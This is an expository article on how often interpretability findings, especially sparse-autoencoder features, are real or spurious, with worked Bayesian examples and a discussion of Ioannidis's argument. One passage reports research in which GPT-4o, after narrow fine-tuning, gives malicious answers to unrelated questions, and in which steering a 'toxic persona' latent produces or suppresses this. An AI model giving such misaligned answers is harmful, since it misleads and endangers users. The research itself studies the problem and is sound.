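# Base rates of real and spurious features in interpretability results

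## How candidate features are found and tested

Interpretability research examines the internal states of a trained neural network to try to explain what it computes. A typical finding is that a component of the network represents a feature, which is a recognisable property of the input such as Arabic script or a mistake in code. Current methods propose thousands or millions of candidate features. Some of the candidates that pass a test are spurious, meaning that the claim about them is false and the data, the method or the search produced the appearance of a feature. How far to believe a positive finding depends on the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are real, and on how often the test passes spurious ones.

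Most of the evidence on the base rates of real and spurious features concerns one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone. Spurious candidate features can arise during SAE training and in the steps between training and publication.

### Activations, directions and superposition

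A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In many layers, each number is the output of a single unit called a neuron. A list of 512 activations is also an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, with a weight for each. Multiplying each activation by the matching weight and adding up the products gives how far the arrow points along that direction. Much of the field works on the hypothesis that networks represent features, or properties of the input, as directions, so that this sum is large when the property is present and near zero otherwise.

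Researchers mostly cannot find features by reading individual neurons, because one neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

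The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in very small networks, including one that has to fit five features into two dimensions. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along either neighbouring direction is 0.31, a false signal small enough for a threshold to remove. When both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at strength 1, the reading along its direction is 0.62, which is harder for a threshold to separate from a genuine signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and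 far fewer neurons than features. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

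### What a sparse autoencoder does

Under superposition, a network has more directions of interest than neurons, and nobody knows those directions in advance. To look for them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that reconstructs the original network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary.

The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes one number for each unit in the dictionary:

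fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so unit *i* stays silent unless *x* points far enough along wᵢ. Each unit is a latent. Many papers call the units "features" from the start, which takes for granted what the later tests are supposed to establish. The decoder then gives each latent a direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds up the active ones:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

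Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes any latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents for each token.

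Bricken and colleagues trained their main SAE on a layer of 512 neurons and gave it 4,096 latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public release of SAEs for the Qwen language models, has dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents for activations of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, with 50 or 100 latents active per token. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) has about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. It decomposes activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model.

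Both terms of the loss concern *x* and its reconstruction, not what the network does with *x* afterwards, so nothing in training specifically favours features that the network uses. Bricken and colleagues concede that their latents could in theory reflect structure in the text data that is irrelevant to the network's function. Activations carry both the statistics of the text and the results of computation, and a latent that captures either will lower the loss. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a lower loss tended to contain more interpretable latents, but they treat the loss as a proxy. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise distinguish reconstruction from the recovery of a given structure.

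Because SAE training does not use the network's output, it does not guarantee that a feature will affect that output. If a feature does affect it, that is evidence that the feature is real.

### From a latent to a published claim

Training produces numbered latents without names. Latent 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, now well known as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, was named in a few steps.

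The researchers ran text through the model and the SAE, ranked the passages by how strongly they activated the latent, and looked at the top 20, which mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. They therefore labelled the latent "descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge". A label at this stage is a hypothesis, and a careful researcher looks for cases that contradict it. Another of their latents fired on a misspelt variable name in Python. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose, so they replaced the label "typo" with "error in code".

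Reading only the strongest examples makes a candidate feature look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until someone checks their weaker activations. Their best-documented latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share is only 25% where the latent is barely active, but 98% above an activation level of 5. Someone who read only the top 20 texts would have missed the weak activations. Similarly, the Golden Gate latent responds weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions.

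Nobody can read texts for millions of latents, so language models now write most labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a Llama model 40 short activating passages per latent and asked for a description, at a cost of about $200 per million latents. They found that top-activating passages yield concise labels that miss much of what the latent does, while passages from every level of activation sometimes yield labels too broad to mean anything. A July 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI illustrates both errors with a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the label "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

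Researchers then give the label an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict where the latent fires from the label alone. In simulation, the older method, the model predicts the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Detection takes less compute because the model only judges which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, particular words in the passages are highlighted, and the model judges whether the highlighting is in the right place. Templeton and colleagues used a simpler rubric for the Golden Gate latent. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 of its activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text), and the strong activations were highly consistent with the label.

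That rubric covers only texts on which the latent fires, so it can show that the bridge is present when the latent is active, but not the reverse. Templeton and colleagues say they had more difficulty measuring whether the latent is active whenever the bridge is present. As a basic check, they fed the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the latent was the most active one each time.

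Detection includes passages that do not activate the latent, usually as a large share of the test. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) scores each label on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that do not. In ordinary text, Paulo and colleagues put activating contexts at less than 0.01% of the total. If a latent fires in one context in 10,000, and its label fits all of those contexts but also one in a hundred of the rest, the label is right 99.5% of the time on the balanced test. In ordinary text, only about 1% of the passages that fit the label would activate the latent. EleutherAI likewise calls randomly chosen counterexamples a weak test of precision. A low score is also ambiguous, since it may reflect a poor label, a weak scoring model or a latent with no simple description. For similar reasons, *Evaluating SAE interpretability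 without explanations* (2025) describes the whole procedure as an indirect measurement of the latent.

Some claims rest on the score alone, but researchers also test others by intervention, changing an activation inside the network and observing the output. Ablation removes part of the activation. Bricken and colleagues ran text up to the Arabic latent's layer, subtracted the latent's contribution and ran the rest of the network. In the contexts they display, predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts share. Steering adds to the activation or holds a latent at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate latent at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

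The intervention's effect on the output is better evidence for the label than more matching texts would be, because the researchers wrote the label from inputs alone and the output could have had nothing to do with bridges. But an activation ten times the natural maximum is far outside normal operation, and Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong enough intervention can force an output that is easy to describe. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a controlled effect supports a claim about the edit, but that explaining the unedited computation requires more evidence. Interventions also identify latents that scores miss. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it.

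A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction without a dictionary. They collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations *x*, and fit weights *w* and an offset *c* so that w · x + c is positive for texts with the concept and negative for the others. This classifier is a linear probe, and *w* is a candidate direction whose label was chosen before the direction was found. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the information is available in the activations, but the network may not use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same reservation about any useful predictor. They also recommend probes on the original activations as the baseline for classifiers built from SAE latents, because the dictionary may add nothing.

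### How the reported latent was chosen

The Golden Gate latent is one of about 34 million in its dictionary. Roughly 65% of these were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves some 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues say they selected their opening examples for straightforward interpretations and that the examples do not represent the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues call their own detailed cases, out of 4,096 latents, "cherry-picked". Both groups also scored random samples, which is the right remedy, but those scores describe the typical latent and do not establish whether a particular latent's label is correct.

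For some claims the search is more systematic. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field. They started with the 2.1 million latents of an SAE at OpenAI and kept the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent. They then read the top-activating texts and wrote labels, including "toxic persona" for the latent that controlled the behaviour best. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly narrows its search to around 30 candidates per model for steering.

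How much a steering result counts as evidence depends on whether steering was used to select the latent or to test it afterward. The Golden Gate latent already had a label, and steering was a check on it. Wang and colleagues selected latents for their strong steering effects, so it is partly a result of the filter that all ten have one. Some latent will always rank first out of 1,000, whatever the size of its effect. Steering the same latents in the opposite direction also suppressed misalignment in several fine-tuned models, which is stronger evidence because the latents weren't selected for that effect.

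Researchers also make choices that a reader may never see. *Qwen-Scope* covers all 64 layers of one of its models, Qwen3.5-27B, with about 80,000 latents each, or some five million in total, at each of two sparsity levels. A researcher can look through any of these layers and settings until something turns up. Labels are also selected. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language-model agent generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about a latent, so the final label is the best of several attempts. Such searches are legitimate and necessary, but the strength of a published example depends partly on how many others were available. A wide enough search will turn up convincing examples even where few candidates are real.

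By the time a latent appears in a paper, it has a label, some texts that match the label well, probably a score, and perhaps a striking steered output. The reader has to judge how likely the label is to be accurate, given all the other latents that could have appeared instead.

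## Deciding what "real" means and which candidates are counted

To calculate a base rate, researchers must say what makes a candidate real and which latents, neurons or directions they are counting. Different answers can give very different rates for the same SAE.

### Five senses of "real"

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four things that researchers call features: neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit, which is a part of the network that carries out some task. Their own definition is purely geometric and covers any subspace of the activations. Every latent meets that definition, so the base rate would be 100% and uninformative. A useful base rate needs a narrower condition for counting a feature as real, and researchers use at least five.

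Under one definition, a latent is real if it matches a ground-truth direction, which is a direction that an experimenter built into the data or the model. Researchers usually measure the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. This definition works only in artificial settings, because nobody has a list of the true directions in an ordinary language model.

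A much weaker condition is that the latent's activation helps predict whether the text has the labelled property. Auto-interpretability scores and probes test for this.

A latent can also carry information from the words in the input even if the network has learned nothing. To count as real, a latent may therefore have to reflect something the network learned in training. Researchers test this by looking for equally good latents in a copy of the network with random weights.

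Others test whether the latent reappears when they retrain the SAE from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers a more demanding definition, in which a feature is a property that any sufficiently large network will reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Under this definition, the feature must recur across networks, not just across SAEs trained on one network.

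Finally, a latent can be real in the sense that the network uses it, meaning that later layers read it and the output depends on it. Philosophers tend to require that a representation be used as well as carry information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive behaviour.

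It is hard to establish whether a model uses a feature, because the answer can depend on the intervention. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting a group of neurons to zero and replacing their values with resampled ones led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in neuroscience. It cites experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region stopped normal singing at once, while permanently damaging the region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream.

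Suppose an SAE latent is labeled "the word April". It fires on nearly every occurrence of the word and almost nowhere else, and it reappears each time researchers retrain the SAE. But an SAE trained on a random-weight copy of the network has an April latent that is just as good, because the identity of the word passes through the random layers. Removing the latent also changes none of the network's predictions, because later layers read the month from another direction. The latent is real if "real" means that it carries information about its label or that it reappears under retraining. It is spurious if "real" means that it results from the network's training or that the network uses it. We can't say whether it matches a ground-truth direction, because nobody built a known direction into the network.

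A latent can have an accurate description and still lack a close match in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose found one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865 out of 1, but the latent it was paired with in a second SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and fired on something unrelated.

### Which candidates go into the pool

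Even with a fixed definition of "real", the rate depends on which candidates are counted. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, and researchers have established which ones the network uses in the way their labels describe.

| Group | Latents | Real | Firings per latent, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very frequent | 200 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Common | 1,800 | 1,180 | 1,000 |
| Rare | 8,000 | 800 | 25 |

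Of all 10,000 latents, 2,000 are real, a base rate of 20%. If the researchers drop the rare latents, 1,200 of the remaining 2,000 are real, or 60%. If they instead weight each latent by how often it fires, the rate is 35%, because real latents produce 1.4 million of the dictionary's 4 million firings per million tokens. If they publish their 50 most convincing latents, of which 40 are real, the rate among published claims is 80%.

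The right rate depends on how it will be used. The weighted rate suits someone who reads the active latents on a text and wants to know how often to trust their labels. Someone judging a single reported latent needs the rate among the candidates that the researchers searched. Leaving out dead latents also raises the share of latents that count as real. That share nearly triples for the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, where about two-thirds of the latents were dead.

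Dropping rare latents helps a great deal in the invented dictionary, but it is less clear whether it helps in practice. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same data and found that the most frequent latents in one of them were shared with all the others, while the least frequent were shared with none. But many unshared latents fired more often than the typical shared one, and overall firing frequency seemed to fall as similarity between the SAEs rose. A frequency filter may therefore remove real latents and keep spurious ones.

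The choice of text also affects which features are counted. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted data but that did not generalize to web text. It would be counted as real on chat data but not on web text.

Published claims have already passed a test, so the share of them that are true is a sensible starting point for someone planning a new test, such as a replication. Anyone who combines that share with the original test result counts the result twice. Published claims are also worded more ambitiously than a bare label. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame the field's immature terminology more than unreliable findings, so this does not mean that half of the claims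 are false. But a published claim may be true only when read more cautiously than its wording naturally suggests.

### Four ways a finding can go wrong

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis of the time, some regions of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that study and sorts the failures of interpretability methods into estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the measurement and the claim.

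Estimation error comes from limited data, random variation between runs and missing statistical corrections. The salmon is an example, since the analysts tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Likewise, someone who tests 10,000 latents unrelated to sentiment at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 500 to correlate with it by chance. A correction for multiple testing would remove most of these.

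Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week as points on a circle, and a researcher permits only single directions as explanations. The direction that points at Monday gives the same reading for Tuesday as for Sunday. More data will not help, because no single direction can describe a circle. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that probes may find different directions on different datasets because each direction captures only part of a larger subspace.

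Under non-identifiability, several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons fires on every doctor, and therefore on every man. Labeling the neuron "doctor" would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, while labeling it "male" would not. More data of the same kind cannot show which label is right, but a sentence about a female doctor could.

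The remaining failure is that researchers measure one thing and claim another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an early language model, from which a linear probe can read parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words barely changed. The probe result was correct evidence that BERT contains information about parts of speech, but it didn't show that BERT uses that information.

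### Why predictive and causal methods fail differently

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces non-identifiability to two sources. The first is underspecification, where the recorded data fit several explanations. This mainly affects predictive methods such as probes and SAEs. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects causal methods such as ablation.

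A predictive method fits a model to recorded activations, so it has no way to choose between models that fit the record equally well. Suppose an SAE has a latent for speech with activation f₁ and direction d₁, and a latent for music with activation f₂ and direction d₂. Another dictionary could replace them with mixtures whose activations are f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂:

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ = (f₁ + f₂) · (d₁ + d₂)/2 + (f₁ − f₂) · (d₁ − d₂)/2

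Both sides give the same reconstruction, although neither of the new latents means "speech" or "music". The sparsity penalty disfavours this mixture, because speech alone now activates two latents instead of one. But Joshi and colleagues point out that several different sparse solutions can have similar losses, so sparsity rules out some solutions but doesn't always leave only one. The natural remedy is to restrict the permitted explanations further.

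Causal methods avoid much of this problem because they change the network instead of only recording it, but they can miss components that are redundant. In an appendix, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher ablates A by setting it to 0, Y does not change because B still carries the input, and the same is true if they ablate B instead. A researcher who ablated one node at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, even though Y no longer depends on X when both are ablated.

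Researchers can resolve overdetermination by testing a wider range of interventions. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes Y become 1, which shows that A affects the output. The same experiment on B gives the same result, and only an explanation that includes both nodes predicts all of these outcomes. Looking for the smallest working circuit does not help, because A and B each work alone and nothing distinguishes them. In a large network, the spare pathways may be active only in some contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate them.

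### Whether there is a set of real features to count

If incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, there may be no single set of real features, in which case the base rate is undefined. This is a more serious problem than real features being hard to find, because better methods could bring us closer to the right count if there were one, but even perfect data and tests can't determine a number that is undefined.

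Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the objection in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

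Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, and they are not sampling errors. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks they trained had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest did not single one out.

Toy networks could exaggerate the problem, because the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four tasks at once, and real language models learn far more tasks. Still, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits for the same task in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* studies three families of language model and finds alternative circuits more often for uncertain answers than for confident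 ones.

It is also unclear how much the alternatives differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that its circuits implement identical functions, so the choice between them would matter little. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits obtained under different but defensible analytic choices are not functionally interchangeable.

All of this concerns circuits, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open whether circuits made of SAE latents have the same problem. The closest evidence for single latents is that two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. We would expect this if there were many good ways to divide up the activations, but poor training could also cause it.

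Realists believe there is a right answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be separated into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. They hold that a good explanation must match the network's intermediate activations at each layer, as well as its output. That standard would exclude many circuits that only give the right answers. But when Méloux and colleagues tested internal steps by intervention in the XOR network, 159 matches remained, so stricter causal tests do not guarantee a unique explanation. Even if realism is true, counting real features still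 requires evidence that singles out the true explanation.

Pragmatists judge a list of features by its usefulness and don't look for a single true one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are best seen as a useful decomposition of the activations, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The weakness of the pragmatic view is that features useful on one task may not stay useful. Joshi and colleagues cite classifiers built on SAE latents that failed when the data changed, and argue that we learn little from success on a task unless it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere.

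An intermediate position is to count only what all the equally good explanations share. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual latents changed between independently trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupied stayed the same. A researcher could then count subspaces instead of latents. How fine the count should be depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the individual elements.

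A base rate requires a claim that is true or false of each candidate and a stated way to determine which, but it does not require researchers to settle this dispute. For example, the claim could be that removing a latent, by a specified method, raises the model's prediction loss on a specified set of texts by at least 1%. Every latent in a given dictionary either meets that condition or does not, even if another dictionary divides the activations differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that researchers are free to choose the question, but once they fix the question, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. Researchers can still choose a question that favours the explanation they prefer, so they have to report their choice.

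This reply keeps the base rate usable but limits what it measures. A rate of 60% in one dictionary is not a count of the network's features, and a second dictionary could have the same rate while sharing few latents with the first. The reply also doesn't cover the claim that a latent is the network's one true representation of a concept when rival decompositions fit equally well under every available test. No stated test can establish that claim, so it has no usable base rate.

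Researchers must also define "real" by something other than the test they are evaluating. If they define a real latent as one with an auto-interpretability score above 0.8 and also use that score as the test, the false-positive rate is zero by definition. To learn how often the test is wrong, they need a separate and usually more laborious way to determine which latents are real, such as ablation on a large sample of text or a model in which they planted the features themselves.

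## Calculating confidence in one positive finding

Once researchers have defined what counts as real and which candidates to count, their confidence in a positive finding should depend on the base rate, π, and two properties of the test. The sensitivity, s, also called power, is the probability that a real feature passes the test. The false-positive rate, a, is the probability that a spurious candidate passes.

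### Counting 1,000 candidates

Suppose researchers test 1,000 latents, of which 100 are real and 900 are spurious. Their test passes 80% of the real latents and 5% of the spurious ones, so 80 real and 45 spurious latents pass. The real ones make up 64% of the 125 that pass, a share called the positive predictive value (PPV). Someone who knows only that a latent came from this pool and passed the test should be 64% confident that it is real.

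With other values, the pool contains 1,000π real latents, of which 1,000πs pass, and 1,000(1 − π) spurious ones, of which 1,000(1 − π)a pass. Dividing the real passes by all the passes removes the 1,000:

PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)a)

This is Bayes' rule for a test that a candidate either passes or fails. The rule is often easier to use with odds, meaning the number of real candidates for each spurious one:

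PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × s / a

The first term on the right is the prior odds, which are 100 to 900 in the example, or 1/9. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is 0.8/0.05 = 16. Multiplying them gives 16 real latents for every 9 spurious ones, so the probability that a positive finding is real is again 64%. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, points out that when researchers reduce a result to pass or fail, the test changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio. More careful work raises confidence in the finding only if it changes π, s or a.

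The following table gives the PPV for some invented values, with s = 0.8 throughout.

| Base rate (π) | PPV if a = 0.05 (likelihood ratio 16) | PPV if a = 0.6 (likelihood ratio 1.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 1.3% |

When a is 0.6, real features still pass more often than artefacts do, but with a base rate of 10%, a pass raises the probability that a feature is real to only 13%. If artefacts pass as often as real features, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the PPV equals the base rate. If artefacts pass more often, a pass is evidence against the claim.

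Making the test more sensitive hardly raises the PPV. With a base rate of 10% and a = 0.6, a test that catches every real feature has a PPV of 16%. Keeping s at 0.8 and cutting a to 0.005 gives a PPV of 95%. The 2024 position paper *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* accordingly recommends that researchers ask how likely their method is to reveal that a hypothesised mechanism is absent, which is the probability 1 − a.

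The base rate also has to come from the right pool. In an example from Pollanen, half the hypotheses come from a group with a base rate of 2% and half from a group with 18%. At a likelihood ratio of 16, the PPV is 64% for the combined pool, but 25% for the first group and 78% for the second. If very rare latents are less often real than common ones, a reader who knows that a latent is very rare should use the base rate for very rare latents.

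Someone who doesn't know the base rate can calculate how high it would have to be for a given level of confidence. For 95% confidence after one pass, the base rate must be at least 54% if the likelihood ratio is 16, and at least about 93% if the ratio is 1.33.

### P-values, thresholds and exact scores

Many tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) and all the other assumptions of the calculation were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations, the first of which is that the p-value is the probability that the tested hypothesis is true. This is wrong because the calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true.

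A threshold of p < 0.05 limits a, the share of spurious candidates that pass. To judge one positive finding, a reader needs the share of passing candidates that are spurious, which is 1 − PPV. Among the 1,000 latents above, a was 5%, but 36% of the passing latents were spurious. With a base rate of 1%, 86% of the passing latents would be spurious.

Even the limit on *a* covers only candidates that are spurious in the way the null hypothesis describes. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. A judge has to find the one intruder among four genuine examples of a latent, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The judge beat guessing at p < 0.05 on 61 of the latents. Guessing every time would have produced about seven such results, so luck explains few of the passes. But some latents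 track an amino acid in the input, and the paper describes these as interpretable "by construction". If "real" means that the network learned the feature in training, such a latent can be spurious despite a low p-value and can pass the test almost every time.

A latent's exact score is also more informative than whether it passed. The median latent in the Boltz-1 study had 42 trials, for which 14 correct answers are enough to reach p < 0.05. A latent with 40 correct answers also passes. The study uses a stricter threshold of 50% accuracy, which a guessing judge would reach at most once in a thousand attempts, but a pass at any threshold doesn't show how far above it the latent scored.

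To use an exact score, a reader replaces s and a with the probabilities of that score among real and spurious candidates. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, does this for a standard comparison of two groups with a sensitivity of 0.78. Passing the 0.05 threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 16, but a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a ratio of about 3, because many passing results are much stronger. With a base rate of 10%, 36% of all passing results are false positives, compared with 76% of those close to the threshold. A p-value of 0.001 has a ratio of almost 100, which leaves an 8% risk of a false positive at the same base rate.

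Colquhoun argues for using the exact result when it is known, and this seems right for judging a single finding. This is harder with an auto-interpretability score because no standard theory gives the distribution of scores for spurious latents. Someone first has to collect the scores of known artefacts and known real features.

### Ioannidis's argument about published findings

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that researchers test many more false hypotheses than true ones, so false positives can outnumber true positives even if every researcher is honest.

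His main example is a search through 100,000 genetic variants for links to schizophrenia. He supposes that about ten are truly linked and that the study has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Six of the linked variants pass, along with about 5,000 others. A pass makes a variant 12 times more likely to be linked, but the probability is still only 0.12%.

Ioannidis then adds a bias term, u. It is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers nevertheless report as positive, for example because they changed a definition, dropped some patients or reported selectively. He assumes that u is the same for true and false hypotheses. Some of the failures in each group then become passes:

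s′ = s + u(1 − s)

a′ = a + u(1 − a)

Bias turns some failed tests into positive findings. False hypotheses fail an unbiased test more often than true ones, so bias raises a proportionally much more than s. In the genetic example, u = 0.1 raises s from 0.60 to 0.64 and a from 0.05 to 0.145, reducing the likelihood ratio from 12 to 4.4. With the 1,000 latents above, u = 0.1 would lower the PPV from 64% to 39%, and u = 0.3 would lower it to 22%.

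Several teams working on the same question can have a similar effect. If ten of them independently test one false hypothesis, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets a positive result at the 5% level, and readers may hear only about that result.

Ioannidis estimated a PPV of 85% for a large, well-run clinical trial of a treatment that had an even chance of working, and 0.1% to 0.15% for exploratory searches with a thousand false relationships for each true one. He concluded that most findings are false in most fields. He also expected more false findings where methods are still experimental (his example was artificial intelligence) and researchers report only the best results.

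### The replies to Ioannidis

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they called Ioannidis's proof partly circular. In his table, only the kinds of study to which he had given a base rate of at least 50% reached a PPV of 50%. They blamed this on his treating every significant result as barely significant, even if its p-value was 0.001, and on his adding a bias term that greatly weakens the evidence even at its lowest setting of 10%. In a longer response, *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature* (2007), they described his general claim as "as yet unproven".

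In his 2007 reply, Ioannidis wrote that his formulas work with any significance threshold and that bias is too well documented to leave out. He also showed that even a test with no errors of its own cannot have a PPV above R/(R + u), where R is the prior odds and u is the bias. A finding therefore can't be more than 50% credible unless u is smaller than R. With u = 0.1, the PPV is at most 53% for a base rate of 10% and 9% for a base rate of 1%.

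The ceiling follows from the assumption that u stays the same however strong the evidence is. That is reasonable if the bias comes from a flaw in the measurement, which can produce strong results as easily as weak ones. It is less reasonable if the bias comes from selective analysis, because researchers can often move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 by changing a definition but would struggle to reach one in a hundred million that way. Goodman and Greenland are therefore right that the model undervalues very strong results, although a strong result is convincing only if the measurement is sound.

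They also disputed the claim that findings are less reliable in popular fields, arguing that more studies produce more false positives but do not increase the proportion of positive results that are false. Ioannidis replied that he had instead calculated the probability that a hypothesis is true given that at least one of several studies supports it. Both calculations are valid, and the right one depends on whether readers see all the results or only the positive ones.

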